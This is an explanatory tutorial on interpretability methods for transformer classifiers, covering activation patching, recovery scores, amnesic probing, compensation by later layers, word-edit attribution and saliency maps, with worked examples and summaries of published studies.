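To find out how layer 6 would have responded to a different output from layer 5, a researcher has to change that output and rerun the later layers. Activation patching does this by replacing a vector in the output with one copied from a run that ended in a different verdict. If the verdict then changes to match that run's, the copied vector probably carries information the verdict depends on.

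### Copying a vector between two runs

The six-layer classifier labels the marathon comment benign, with a final margin of −0.8 (toxic minus benign). Suppose that changing "ran the whole marathon" to "ruined the whole marathon" makes the verdict toxic, with a margin of +1.6. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs, which here would be:

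1. Run the classifier on the "ruined" comment, the source, and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the "ran" comment, the destination, and record the margin.
3. Run it on the "ran" comment again, but replace one vector with its saved value from the source. This could be what layer 6's attention block writes to the class token. Everything after it runs as usual.

The result is a recovery score:

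recovery = (patched margin − destination margin) / (source margin − destination margin).

If the patched margin is +1.0, the recovery is (1.0 + 0.8) / (1.6 + 0.8) = 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch left the margin unchanged, and 1 means the margin reached the source's. Scores for different components needn't add up to 1, so 0.75 doesn't mean that this block made three quarters of the decision. A patch can also raise the score without changing the verdict, which flips only when the margin crosses zero. That happens at a recovery of 0.33 here, and would happen at 0.67 when copying in the opposite direction.

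When a flip appears in the last layer, the result of patching depends heavily on which vector is replaced. Replacing the whole class-token vector after layer 6 always gives a recovery of 1, because the classifier head uses only that vector. Replacing the starting vector of "ran" with that of "ruined" also gives 1, because this effectively changes the input. Patching only a block's output is more informative, but the block may be passing on a difference that arose earlier. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a patched component's output was computed from the source run's version of everything before it. They suggest starting with whole vectors, moving to smaller components, and finishing with path patching, which lets the copied value affect only one chosen later component.

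Patching also detects only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. The word "monster" appears in both comments, so this pair can help show what overturned the early lead for "toxic", but not what created it. Testing what created it would require using another pair, perhaps with "legend" in place of "monster", and measuring the margin after layer 4 as the outcome. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an internal quantity such as a probe's score can serve as the outcome.

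### Restoring a verdict and destroying one

A researcher can patch in two directions to explain why the marathon comment is benign. Copying a component's output from the toxic run into the benign one tests whether its usual output was necessary for "benign". Copying from the benign run into the toxic one tests whether that usual output is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and illustrate this with two components that feed a third.

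| How components A and B combine | Copy one into a run that lacks the verdict | Replace one in a run that has the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict needs both | No change, because the other is still missing | The verdict is lost |
| Either is enough | The verdict is restored | No change, because the other still supports it |

Trying only to restore the verdict will miss both components in the first case, and trying only to destroy it will miss both in the second. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by human preference, uses the destroying direction by default but recommends the restoring direction for finding components that can flip a preference on their own.

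### Patching safety verdicts

In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) patched three vision-language models that judge whether an image and a prompt are safe together. They built 57 pairs in which one word of the prompt changes, such as "Can I plug my computer in here?" and "Can I plug my finger in here?" Another 60 pairs keep the prompt, such as "Can I swim here now?", and change part of the image. Two annotators had to agree that every image and prompt was harmless by itself and that only one combination in each pair was unsafe. The models answered "Yes" for safe and "No" for unsafe.

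For patching, the researchers kept only pairs in which a model judged both inputs correctly, which left 26 to 36 text pairs and 15 to 25 image pairs per model. They replaced residual-stream vectors one layer at a time, in both directions. For text edits, they patched the changed word, each later position, and the final token, where the model produces its answer. For image edits, they patched the tokens of the edited region together, the key word in the prompt, or the final token.

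In all three models, patching the changed word or region had a large effect in early layers and almost none in late ones. Patching the final token had almost no effect in early layers and a large one in late layers. The researchers define the handoff layer as the first layer where copying the final token's vector from the safe run into the unsafe run gives an average recovery above 0.5. The table numbers layers from 0.

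| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 64 | 28 | 48 |
| Handoff layer, text edits | 45 | 19 | 26 |
| Handoff layer, image edits | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Recovery one layer before and at the handoff, image edits | 0.086, 0.513 | 0.068, 0.526 | 0.394, 0.903 |
| First layer where the readout's AUC passes 0.9, image edits | 40 | 18 | 20 |
| AUC for the model's verdict at the handoff, image edits | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.995 |
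| AUC for the dataset's label at the last layer, image edits | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

For text edits, almost any model of this kind would show both ends of this pattern, because the two inputs initially differ only at the changed word and the answer ultimately depends only on the final token. The useful findings are the depth at which the effect moves from the changed word to the final token, and the small average effect of the positions in between. The second finding is uncertain, because averaging over many positions could hide one that matters, and patching them one at a time would miss information spread across several.

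The handoff may also look more abrupt than it is, because the researchers calculated recovery from the probability of "safe" instead of the margin. Suppose the two runs have margins of −8 and +8. A patch that moves the margin from −8 to −2 recovers 38% of the gap in margins but only 12% of the gap in probabilities. Moving it to +2 recovers 63% and 88%, respectively, so a fairly steady change in the margin can look like a jump in the probability.

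The readout in the table uses the average difference between the final-token vectors of safe and unsafe inputs. For each pair, the researchers calculated this direction from the other pairs and scored the two held-out inputs along it. They included pairs that the models misjudged. At the handoff layer, the scores predicted the model's own verdict on image edits with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.995. They predicted the dataset's labels less well, with an AUC that levelled off at 0.75 to 0.82 in later layers, even though the direction was calculated using those labels. An auditor could therefore use such a readout to predict the model's answer, but it is a much poorer guide to whether the input is safe.

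In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the verdict on image edits was readable at layer 40, but patching did not pass 0.5 until layer 44. At layer 43, replacing the entire final-token vector still recovered only 0.086, so the information was readable at the right position before it could determine the outcome. A likely explanation is that later attention blocks were still bringing in evidence from the unpatched image tokens, which outweighed the copied vector. The size of the gap is less certain, because the two thresholds measure different things and the readout used all 60 pairs while patching used 25. InternVL3-8B showed no gap on image edits.

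The researchers also added the average safe-minus-unsafe direction to the final token of unsafe inputs. This moved the verdict in roughly the same late layers as patching did, and sometimes overshot. Since the direction came from other pairs, different examples must share at least part of the verdict signal.

However, a handoff is different from a flip across layers, because the study measures where a vector can change the verdict, not which label led at each layer of a single run. The study patched only correctly judged pairs, so the results may not hold for a model's mistakes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues claim only that the final-token state can influence the verdict, not that it is necessary.

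### Working out the answer and putting it into words

*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) tested whether prompted models translate a finished answer into the required label word by patching between prompts with different label words. In the source prompt, the worked examples use "true" and "false" to mark whether one sentence follows from another. The destination prompt uses "cat" for "true" and "dog" for "false". The prompts end with different test sentences, chosen so that the model answers "true" to the source prompt and "dog" to the destination prompt.

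The researchers copied the last token's vector from the source into the destination, one layer at a time. The flip rate is the share of cases where the output becomes "cat", the source's answer in the destination's vocabulary. The results below are for Gemma-7B on the MultiNLI dataset.

| Layers patched | Usual output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | "dog" | The destination's own answer survives |
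| 18 to 20 | "cat", with a flip rate of at least 70% for nearly all label words | The copied vector carries the answer, and later layers supply the word |
| 21 to 27 | Increasingly "true" | The copied vector already carries the source's label word |

The middle result is hard to explain unless the vector contains an answer that isn't yet tied to a particular word. Tao and colleagues found similar patterns in three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and on film reviews and news topics. They mostly used settings where the model was at least 70% accurate, so the two stages may be less distinct when a model does poorly on the task.

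The copied vector might, however, only describe the source's test sentences, leaving the destination's later layers to solve the task again. To check this, Tao and colleagues kept the label words the same but used source examples that taught a different task, such as detecting negation, while the destination prompt still asked whether one sentence follows from another. If the vector contained only a description of the sentences, the output should not follow the source's task. In all but one setting, flip rates rose clearly above the 50% baseline before the layers where the label-word experiment stopped working. This suggests that the vector already contained an answer to the source's task, though the rates varied more than in the main experiment.

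The same swap could help show whether a prompted classifier that switches labels in its late layers is changing its answer or only the wording. A researcher could copy the last token's vector from just before the flip into a prompt with renamed labels and correct examples. If the output matches the final verdict, the answer was probably settled before the flip. If it matches the label that led before the flip, the later layers of the original run probably changed the answer itself. Early layers would be unsuitable for this test, since patching them had little effect in Gemma-7B.

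### Removing what a probe can read

Amnesic probing, introduced earlier, tests whether a model uses information that a probe can read. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this by removing the directions that a linear probe uses. With one direction u of length 1, the edited vector is

h′ = h − (u · h) u.

Removing the direction u from a vector sets the component along u to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. One removal may not be enough, because another probe can often find the same property along a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the removal until a new probe does little better than always guessing the most common class.

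They applied this to BERT's word predictions. Probes could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end with 83%, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common class. Yet removing the start information raised word accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%, and removing the end information raised it to 94.3%. The weak relationship noted earlier, between how readable a property was and how much its removal mattered, is based on only six properties.

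A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because removing many directions damages a vector whatever they represent. The main control removes the same number of random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment and compared the original method with others, including mean projection. For each class, mean projection removes only the direction from the average of the other classes to that class's average. Word accuracy was 94.12% before any removal.

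| Property removed | Method | Number of projections | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | Original | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| Detailed part of speech | Original | 765 | 14.6% | 4.86% |
| Grammatical relation | Original | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Broad part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% |
| Detailed part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
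| Grammatical relation | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so around 770 projections leave very little of them. Mean projection passes this control for all three properties. It suits a two-label classifier particularly well because it needs only one direction, the difference between the two class averages.

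Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct property labels back to the edited model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy returns, the missing property can account for the damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that, with mean projection, accuracy returned to almost 97% for all three properties. But retraining also improves accuracy, so the recovery is weaker evidence that the missing property caused the damage.

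*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applies the method to classifiers with a trained head that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It removes features such as the relation between two words from the final representation, then runs the head on what remains. Removing the verdict itself at that point would be pointless because, in a linear head, removing the direction that separates the labels gives every input the same margin, apart from any effect of normalisation.

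For the marathon comment, the more useful test is to remove the toxic-versus-benign direction from the [CLS] vector after layer 4 and then run layers 5 and 6. If the final margin changes much more than it does after random removals, the later layers use the early evidence. If it barely changes, they may not use that evidence, or they may replace it from other positions. Elazar and colleagues saw such replacement in BERT. After they removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. They did not edit the [CLS] vector in those layer tests, so anyone applying their method to a [CLS] classifier would need to do so.

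### Unnatural combinations of vectors

Patching a vector from one run into another may create a combination of vectors that no real input produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the patched vector may be incompatible with its new context. Replacing a vector with zeros, as Halawi and colleagues did with the false induction heads, carries a similar risk.

Zhang and Nanda show that this is a practical problem. They gave GPT-2 sentences that mention two people and end with a phrase like "John gave a book to", which the model should complete with the other person's name. In normal runs, a group of attention heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. When the researchers corrupted the input with random noise, these heads split their attention almost evenly between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the components that normally guide these heads then gave a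 recovery of only 0.49, because the noise had disrupted more of the network than the information it was meant to remove. When the researchers instead corrupted the input by swapping one name for another, the recovery was 1.04.

The best reply is to use two natural inputs that differ as little as possible, as in the safety study. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends held-out inputs and control patches that copy unrelated vectors. For the marathon comment, one control would copy layer 6's attention output from another benign comment. That patch shouldn't make the verdict toxic.

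Controls also matter because a patch can raise the recovery score just by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that such a patch tends to weaken the wrong answer, which improves the margin. In the marathon example, moving the margin from −0.8 to 0 gives a recovery of 0.33 without adding any evidence for "toxic". For a confident safety verdict, damage that leaves "Yes" and "No" equally likely gives a recovery of about 0.5, which is the threshold for the handoff layer. Damage can't explain the safety study's overall pattern, because recovery kept rising towards 1 in later layers. But the exact handoff layers for image edits in Qwen and InternVL are less certain, because recovery there was only 0.513 and 0.526.

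### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can compensate for an ablation, so a block may be important even if disabling it doesn't change the verdict. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated, which they call the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 0.7 of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a block that adds 2.0 to the margin would lower the final margin by only 0.6.

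Ahmad and colleagues argue that these later components aren't backups that switch on after damage. They were already opposing the main signal, and weakening that signal weakens their opposition. To test this, the researchers varied the strength λ of the one or two neurons that contribute most to a model's true-or-false verdict. A value of 1 is the normal run, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the value from the opposite statement. They found that a later component's contribution to the correct verdict roughly follows a straight line:

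contribution = a + γλ.

For example, with a = 1 and γ = −3, a neuron contributes −2 in the normal run, +1 when the signal is absent, and +4 when the signal is reversed. Someone who compared only the first two values could mistake the change for an emergency response.

Of the 81 later components tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. These results are good evidence that much apparent compensation is part of the normal computation. They are weaker evidence that all compensation is, because the models performed one task and the researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth.

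Under either account, a block can contribute to the flip even if intervening on it leaves the verdict unchanged. A researcher can test for compensation by patching at several strengths, or by disabling the block together with the later components that respond to it. The block's direct effect can also be used to measure the contribution that compensation hides.

### Pairs that barely differ

Recovery divides a patch's effect on the margin by the gap between the two runs, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small. If the margins are −0.05 and +0.05, a patch that moves the margin by 0.3 has a recovery of 3. The jet classifier's circuit tests had this problem, with an average gap of only 0.068. The same issue affects ablation. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing a neuron's value with its dataset average can be a very large intervention on pairs where the neuron's two values are close.

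Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues required the probability of "safe" to be above 0.5 in one run and below 0.5 in the other, with a gap of more than 0.00000001. The minimum gap prevents division by zero, but a pair with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would still qualify. For that pair, a change of 0.05 would count as a recovery of 2.5.

One remedy is to set a minimum gap before patching, such as 1 in the margin, though this excludes borderline inputs that may be of most interest. Another is to divide the total shift across all pairs by the total gap. Suppose a patch shifts one pair by 2.0 out of a gap of 4.0 and another by 0.3 out of a gap of 0.1. The second pair's recovery of 3 raises the average recovery to 1.75, while the ratio of the totals is 2.3 / 4.1, or 0.56. For a single borderline comment, the margins before and after the patch are more informative than any ratio.

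## What in the input made the later layers change the label?

Patching might show that layer 6's attention block changed the verdict on the marathon comment, but a moderator who asks why the comment passed wants to know which part of the input made the difference, such as a joke, a negation or a quotation. To link the layer to the input, a researcher can measure how much each part of the input affects the margin just before and just after the label changes.

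### Comparing each word's effect at two layers

Suppose a 12-layer sentiment classifier reads this review: "A charming, funny film, said nobody." The margin, which is the positive score minus the negative score, is +1.6 after layer 10, +0.4 after layer 11 and −0.9 after layer 12. The label flips in layer 12, but the margin starts falling in layer 11, so the "before" reading should come from layer 10.

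The researcher then edits one word at a time, reruns the whole classifier and records both margins. The effect of a word at layer ℓ is

effect(ℓ) = margin for the original − margin for the edited sentence,

and the word's late effect is effect(12) − effect(10). This is the same as the margin's change between the two layers in the original sentence minus its change in the edited one. A late effect near zero means that the fall happens with or without the word.

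| Edit | Margin after layer 10 | Margin after layer 12 | Effect at layer 10 | Effect at layer 12 | Late effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.6 | −0.9 | | | |
| "A" becomes "The" | +1.6 | −0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Delete "charming" | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Delete "funny" | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| "film" becomes "movie" | +1.6 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "said" becomes "says" | +1.5 | −0.9 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
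| "nobody" becomes "everybody" | +1.9 | +2.1 | −0.3 | −3.0 | −2.7 |

The word "nobody" has little effect at layer 10 but the largest effect at layer 12. Replacing it changes the verdict and removes the entire 2.5 fall in the margin. The two adjectives also have sizeable late effects, because their praise raises the margin at layer 10 but slightly lowers it at layer 12, where "said nobody" has turned it into mockery. Editing either the praise or the word that reverses it reduces the same fall, so the late effects add up to −4.9, almost twice the actual fall, and can't be read as each word's percentage share of it.

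These results would show that the late change in this sentence depends on having "nobody" rather than "everybody". They wouldn't show that layers 11 and 12 read the word directly, because an earlier layer may have processed it at its own position and later attention may have used the result. They also wouldn't show that the classifier recognises sarcasm, because it may only have learned that "nobody" is common in bad reviews. Testing "Nobody could dislike this charming, funny film" would help distinguish these two explanations, because a simple association with the word should still push the margin towards "negative".

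The small effect at layer 10 could also come from a readout mismatch, so the comparison is worth repeating with a second readout. Also, if margins typically spread twice as widely at layer 12 as at layer 10, every effect will look twice as large there. Dividing each effect by the usual spread of margins at its layer corrects for this. A difference in spread can't explain the change of sign for "charming" and "funny".

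### Deleting or replacing

Deleting a word is simple but can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, such as "A charming, funny film, said". Replacing it keeps the grammar but measures its effect only relative to the replacement. Replacing "nobody" with "critics" might give quite a different result from replacing it with "everybody", so it is safer to try several replacements and report the range. Edits that should not affect the label, such as changing "film" to "movie", show how much the margin moves from changes in wording alone.

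*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) describes two standard tools for explaining text classifiers, LIME and SHAP, which work in a similar way. LIME repeatedly removes or replaces words and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the resulting predictions. SHAP uses game theory to assign each word a positive or negative contribution. Both typically need thousands of edited sentences. *PLEX* avoids this by training a small network to predict LIME and SHAP scores from BERT's vectors.

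A researcher could apply LIME or SHAP to the layer-10 margin as easily as to the output. One run of the classifier gives the margins at every layer, so comparing two layers takes no more runs than explaining the verdict alone. The table above needs only seven runs. But a linear model would describe "nobody" poorly, because the word's effect depends on the praise before it. Swapping "nobody" for "everybody" in "A film, said nobody" would test that dependence.

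### A real case with "not"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that differ only by a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". Each of the 648 pairs has two candidate answers, one correct for each version, so the difference between the two answers' logits works like a class margin.

In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the negation moved the margin towards the correct answer in 97.4% of pairs, but the shift was often too small to change which answer led. The correct answer led in only 50.5% of the negated prompts.

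From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers then let each token attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 67.8%, which suggests that late attention was promoting the answer that ignores "not". This figure is probably a little optimistic, since the researchers picked the best starting layer using the same prompts. The logit lens reached only 53.6% at its best layer, so the lens alone would have given little sign of the problem in this model.

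The study also shows how a model can encode a word many layers before the word affects its answer. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly from the vector at the end of the negated phrase. But the attention that mattered most for using the negation in the answer was around layer 14. In the invented review, the model could likewise have processed "nobody" at the word's own position long before layer 11.

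To find the blocks that respond to the negation, Zhou and colleagues measured each block's direct contribution to the margin with and without "not", then subtracted the second from the first. The difference is a useful addition to the word table because it gives the effect of one word on one block, but it leaves out the block's effect through later blocks.

### Image maps from class scores

An image has no words to delete, but its patches can play the same role. Vilas and colleagues start from their projection of the class token onto the classes after block b, and calculate the cross-entropy loss for a chosen class, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. They then take the gradient of this loss with respect to the attention that the class token pays to each patch in that block, and reverse the sign:

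importance of patch i = − ∂loss(b) / ∂attention(i, b).

A positive score means that slightly more attention to the patch would make the chosen class more probable. Each block and attention head gets its own map, which the researchers can lay over the image as a heatmap, and the sum of these maps gives one for the whole network. They can also draw maps for two rival classes. For example, ViT-B/32 labels an image of an impala as an ibex, and they can compare the maps for the two classes to find which parts of the image support each label.

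They tested the combined maps by removing patches from the input in order of importance and tracking accuracy. If the maps are good, accuracy should stay high when the least important patches are removed first and fall quickly when the most important are removed first. The table compares the area under the accuracy curve for the combined maps and for an established method from Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

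| Removal order | Vilas and colleagues | Chefer and colleagues | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first | 83.63% | 84.54% | Higher |
| Most important first | 41.28% | 39.29% | Lower |

The older method did slightly better than the new maps in both tests, but the new maps clearly beat a random order. Removing up to 60% of the least important patches left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The improvement would be less impressive if the maps were drawn for the correct class, because the ranking would then have used the correct label.

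This is decent evidence that the combined maps find patches that matter to the verdict, but it doesn't test the maps for single blocks, which are the ones needed to explain a flip. Those maps also describe what would happen if the class token attended more to a patch, so a patch can score highly even if it received almost no attention weight. Vilas and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the maps with the actual attention weights. To explain a late change from "impala" to "ibex", it would be better to use the margin between those two classes instead of the loss for one of them, then mask the highest-scoring patches and measure the margin before and after the label changes.

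*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024), a later method, has a different drawback for explaining flips. It also takes gradients of class scores at every layer, but it sets negative gradients to zero before averaging. Its maps did well in similar removal tests on 50,000 ImageNet images. But without the negative values, a map for "impala" can't show a region that lowered the "impala" score, and such a region may be what caused the flip.

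### A late position holds more than its own word

By layer 11, the vector at "film" also contains information about its neighbours, so looking at which positions the class token attends to is not a substitute for the edits. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in pre-trained BERT, using gradients to estimate how strongly each input token affects each later vector. The median share of this influence that came from a position's own token was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

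A share of 10.7% is still well above the 1.7% that each token would get from an equal split, since the texts had about 58 tokens. A trained linear map could also identify the original token at 93% of positions in the last layer. So a position usually keeps its word's identity while also holding a lot of information about other words. High attention to the "film" position in layer 11 could therefore be picking up information about "charming" or the whole clause.

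A further problem with attention weights is that different sets of them can produce exactly the same output when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT-base), as Brunner and colleagues prove. Editing the input avoids both problems because it changes the word itself, and the margin reflects the word's effect through every route.

### Different edits can reverse the same verdict

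Suppose the researcher lengthens the review to "A charming, funny film, said nobody, yet I loved it", and the margins become +4.1 after layer 10 and +1.6 after layer 12. The verdict is now positive, as it was with "everybody". But the margin still falls by 2.5, so the late effect is zero. The new words raised the margin enough to keep it positive despite the fall. Both edits keep the label positive at both layers, so the labels alone don't show that only "everybody" removes the fall.

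Conversely, if the review ended "said nobody, and I hated it", either phrase might be enough for a negative verdict, so editing one at a time would make both look unimportant. Editing them together would show that they matter, just as disabling redundant components together does.

### A story for any trajectory

Several explanations fit the trajectory of the invented review equally well. The most obvious is that the classifier detects the praise first and the joke later. It's also possible that the readout leans towards "positive" at layer 10 for every review, or that the last two layers lower the margin on every input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a basic problem in the field that incompatible explanations can fit the same observations. It also cites work in which heatmaps over images still looked plausible after researchers had randomised the network's weights.

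The accounts predict different things. If the last layers lower every margin by about 2.5, changing "nobody" to "everybody" should not stop the margin from falling. Writing down such a prediction before running the edit helps. Another quick check is to show a colleague the review with a trajectory taken from a different review. If they can explain that trajectory just as easily, the explanation probably came mostly from reading the sentence rather than from the layers.

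Asking a prompted model why it changed its answer is no substitute for examining its computation. Its reply is more generated text, and the same paper notes that such explanations often don't match the computation.

### What non-experts made of these readings

People who aren't researchers may also have to interpret a flip. *PatchLens* tested a browser tool that shows logit-lens words in a grid of layers and positions and lets users patch by dragging a cell from one prompt to another. The study randomly assigned 61 people without a formal AI background to this tool or to Transformer Explainer, which teaches how the architecture works.

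On a 13-question test, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.78 to +0.34, so the comparison is inconclusive. The test also provides little evidence about how well people can read a flip, because its questions cover topics such as chatbot memory and context limits, and none involves interpreting a lens reading or a patch.

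The other results are less firm but more useful here. In written comments, 38% of PatchLens users mentioned trouble understanding what the display meant, compared with 24% for the other tool. PatchLens users' ratings of their own understanding exceeded their test accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine in the other group. One user liked seeing "all of the possibilities the AI ran through to create a response". That may be loose phrasing, or the user may have mistaken the top word at each layer for an option the model had considered.

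Patching also caused trouble. One participant spent a long time on it and doubted that it had ever worked. As the paper points out, a researcher can learn from a patch that leaves the output unchanged, but a learner can't easily tell it from a broken tool. In a more encouraging earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students, nine of the ten who finished found potentially interesting behaviour in their own prompts, though they struggled to draw general conclusions from it. *PatchLens* recommends stating the limits of a result where the user reads it, which is good advice for written reports too.

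### Wording that matches the evidence

The logit lens alone can only describe scores. Barez and colleagues note that it doesn't test what role the decoded labels play in the computation. Researchers can edit the input to support claims about words, or use patching to support claims about components.

For the patching row below, suppose the researcher takes the attention output at the class token in layers 11 and 12 of the "everybody" run and copies it into the original run. The margin rises from −0.9 to +1.5, while the same patch from another negative review raises it only to −0.8.

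| Evidence | A sentence the analyst could defend | A sentence that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens only | "Read with the model's own output head, 'positive' led after layers 10 and 11, and 'negative' led after layer 12." | "The model believed the review was positive until it noticed the sarcasm." |
| Logit lens and input edits | "Changing 'nobody' to 'everybody' made the verdict positive and removed the late fall in the margin. No other single-word edit we tried changed the verdict." | "Layers 11 and 12 changed the label because they read the word 'nobody'." |
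| Logit lens, input edits and patching | "For this review, the attention outputs of layers 11 and 12 carry enough of the difference between 'nobody' and 'everybody' to change the verdict." | "Layers 11 and 12 are where the classifier detects sarcasm." |
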